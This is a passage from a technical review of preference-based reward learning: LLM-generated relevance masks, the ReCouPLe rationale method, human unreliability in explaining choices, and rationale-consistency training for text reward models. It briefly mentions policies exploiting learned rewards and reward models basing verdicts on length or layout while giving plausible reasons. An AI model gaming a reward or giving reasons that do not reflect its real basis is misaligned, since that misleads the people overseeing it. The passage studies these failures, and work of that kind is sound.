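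People often give vaguer instructions than "Stay away from the laptop," such as "Stay away" or "Table." For these, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggested what the person had meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask kept.

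| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Low precision means that some irrelevant inputs escape the penalty, and low recall means that some inputs people care about are penalised. Clarification left fewer irrelevant inputs in the masks but did not recover more of the relevant ones. The perfect recall for clear instructions may overstate GPT-4o's ability, because each of these preferences involved only one feature. Hard masking had failed in tests where up to five features mattered, which gave GPT-4o more chances to miss one.

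The researchers repeated the comparison on a physical arm, using 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave for 50 preferences. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the motion with the highest learned reward instead of the best one. Regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with generated masks than it was for the network without a mask. Because the choice was limited to recorded motions, nothing could exploit the learned reward by pushing an input to an extreme, as the spinning arm did in the reaching task.

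A generated mask is also a guess based on general knowledge. The correct mask for "Stay away from the laptop" excludes the orientation of the arm's tip, so the learned reward doesn't depend on how the mug is tilted. This was correct for the simulated people, whose preferences the researchers had defined. Someone with a full cup of coffee would care a lot about tilt but might not think to mention it.

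### Using a rationale as a direction

A mask requires a list of named variables, but ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues proposed along with the box example, works on a learned embedding and so can also be used with images. Each comparison comes with a rationale, such as "the cube is larger". A trainable network turns a behaviour τ into an embedding φ(τ), and a frozen text encoder turns the task description into an embedding θ and the rationale into an embedding ψ. The reward is the dot product φ(τ) · θ.

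ReCouPLe splits the behaviour's embedding into a part that lies along the rationale's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to r∥ alone, so the part along the rationale has to explain the choice. A further term restricts r⊥, and the method has two variants of it. If Δ means the preferred behaviour's value minus the rejected one's, they minimise:

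- ReCouPLe-EC (equality constraint): (Δr⊥)², which pushes the remainder to be the same for both behaviours.
- ReCouPLe-IC (inequality constraint): −log σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥), plus the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the whole reward. This pushes the rationale to account for more of the score gap than everything else does.

Both variants also penalise r∥ when it exceeds a set fraction of the total reward. This keeps the network from encoding everything along the rationale.

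Most of the benefit comes from the restriction on r⊥. In a test with two tasks, removing the restriction lowered average accuracy after a colour swap from 87.2% to 72.6%.

The direction for "the cube is larger" may not come to represent size. The text encoder supplies a fixed list of numbers, and the behaviour network starts with no link between those numbers and anything it observes. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the network could encode redness along that direction and still satisfy every term in the loss.

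The training tasks prevent this. In the "pick" task the larger cube is always red, and in the "place" task it is always blue, but both tasks use the same rationale. Size is the simplest property that explains the choices in both. Much like the environment labels in invariant risk minimisation, the shared rationale links comparisons that have the same cause but different correlates. A network that recognises the task might still learn a separate colour rule for each one, so the method makes this shortcut harder but does not rule it out. Every reported colour test of ReCouPLe includes tasks with opposite colours, so there is no evidence that a rationale helps when the correlation is the same in every task.

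### Results when the colours change

The table shows accuracy on the "pick" task after the researchers swapped the cubes' colours. All but the first model also trained on a second task, which was "place" for the models that received state variables and "push" for those that received images.

| Reward model | State variables | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, one task | 54.0% | 16.7% |
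| Bradley–Terry, two tasks | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, with an added loss for the rationale | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 70.7% |

With images as input, the baselines mostly relied on colour. ReCouPLe-EC corrected this, although it still chose the wrong cube in 29% of pairs. The fairest baseline is the Bradley–Terry model with two tasks, because it learned from the same comparisons as ReCouPLe-EC.

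The third model trained φ · ψ to predict the choice, but the gain was small. Nothing stopped the rest of the embedding from using colour. All five models received a task description that already mentioned "the larger cube". As with the unmasked network in *Masked IRL*, supplying the relevant words as an input had little effect unless the loss also restricted what else the model could use.

With images from four tasks, both variants of ReCouPLe reached at least 96% on every colour-swapped task. But with state variables, neither scored highest on the "pull" task. ReCouPLe-EC got 86.0%, compared with 90.7% for the multi-task Bradley–Terry model and 91.3% for the model with the added rationale loss. The single-task baseline got 86.7%, so it can't have relied heavily on colour, and there was little for a rationale to correct. With three training runs per model, gaps of a few points could be due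 to chance.

In the background-colour tests, ReCouPLe-EC raised accuracy from the plain Bradley–Terry model's 23.3% to 71.3% on pushing, and from 11.3% to 76.0% on pushing around a wall. ReCouPLe-IC reached 79.3% and 90.0%. The pairs in these tests came with several different rationales, and the two behaviours in a pair often differed in ways the rationale did not mention. ReCouPLe-EC's equality constraint penalises all such differences, including legitimate ones.

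Rationales may not be needed for every pair. When only a quarter of the comparisons had one, ReCouPLe-EC still scored 78.3% on the colour-swapped "pick" task with state variables as input. But these rationales were all the same sentence, so a small sample was enough to determine the direction, and varied rationales would probably require a larger one. Replacing the sentence with 16 paraphrases per task raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%, even though some paraphrases mentioned colour, as in "red cube is larger".

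ReCouPLe-EC also gained more than the baseline from additional comparisons. As comparisons per task increased from 200 to 2,000, its accuracy on "pick" rose from 73.3% to 91.3%, while the two-task Bradley–Terry model's rose from 57.3% to 69.3%.

The researchers also used the learned rewards to score recorded behaviour, then trained policies on it. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the baselines' rewards. This is a harder test than ranking pairs, but training from recordings gives a policy less opportunity to find new behaviour that exploits the reward.

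### Do people know their own reasons?

In these experiments, a program rather than a person assigned the rationale for each choice. In the cube tasks, it attached the same reason to every comparison. In the tasks with several rationales, it calculated how much each component of the true reward contributed to the difference in reward between two behaviours, and picked components with larger contributions more often. It sometimes gave a secondary reason, but it never gave one outside the true reward or simulated an annotator forgetting the reason for a choice.

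*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

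Some justifications matched the original choice, so people hadn't always forgotten it. The responses were unfamiliar, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests many choices were close. People are probably more reliable about a box that has to hold toys. Showing both responses on the justification page would make a mix-up easier to spot.

A person can remember a choice correctly and still be wrong about its cause. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Instead, they described differences in quality that did not exist.

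Such mistakes would affect the two methods differently. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers because of its length, but doesn't realize this and says it was more accurate. If a relevance mask could make the reward ignore length, the label would become an ordinary labeling error. ReCouPLe requires the direction for accuracy to explain the choice, so the network could learn to treat length as accuracy.

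A mistaken reason can still be better than none, though. The annotator may sincerely want accurate answers and would not defend a preference for long ones. The stated reason is then a better guide than the choice to what the reward model should learn. But it helps only if the reason can override the label during training, and ReCouPLe instead trains the reward model to make the two agree.

People may sometimes have no stable preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form opinions on the spot, especially about values. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The reasons people give for such judgements may be equally unstable.

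User studies are better evidence that people can communicate what is relevant than that they can work it out for themselves. In the studies of FERL, SIRL and feature-level preferences, researchers told participants which features or preferences to convey, and the demonstrators for *Masked IRL* were experts following assigned preferences. The drivers in the study by Basu and colleagues explained their own preferences and then judged the resulting behaviour, but there were only ten of them.

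### Written reasons for judging text

Human rationales for text already exist on a larger scale. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences between two responses. Their reward models are language models that list reasons before giving a verdict. To check those reasons, the researchers had GPT-5 break each expert's explanation into separate points. Another model then matches these points one-to-one with the reward model's reasons. Rationale consistency is the average share of expert points that are matched.

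One example asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the response that kept to the limit and mentioned the game's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose that response. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the experts' four points. Those o3-mini gave covered none of them, and concerned layout, emojis and the response's own statement that it was under the limit. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

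The researchers then trained a reward model with

training reward = rationale score × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not),

where the rationale score is higher when reasons that match the experts' appear near the top of the list. A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. Rationale consistency rose to 37%, compared with 25% when training rewarded only correct verdicts. Accuracy was 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, another set of test pairs. These results were 3 and 7 points better than training on verdicts alone. Optimising a policy against the reward model also improved its creative writing.

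This is the best evidence so far that real human reasons can improve a reward model for text. It doesn't show that the improved model relies less on spurious correlates, because a model can write sensible reasons and still base its verdict on length or layout. A swap test, such as exchanging the answers' formats, would check this more directly. The score is also reliable only if the experts mentioned everything important, since a valid point they left out earns nothing and can lower the score if it comes before a point that matches one of theirs.

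Reward models can also write reasons without being given any by people. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to reason before judging, and they outperformed some much larger models by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks. Such reasoning can help a model check a calculation or notice a broken instruction. But like a generated relevance mask, it relies on the language model's existing assumptions about quality and adds no new information about what a particular person wants.
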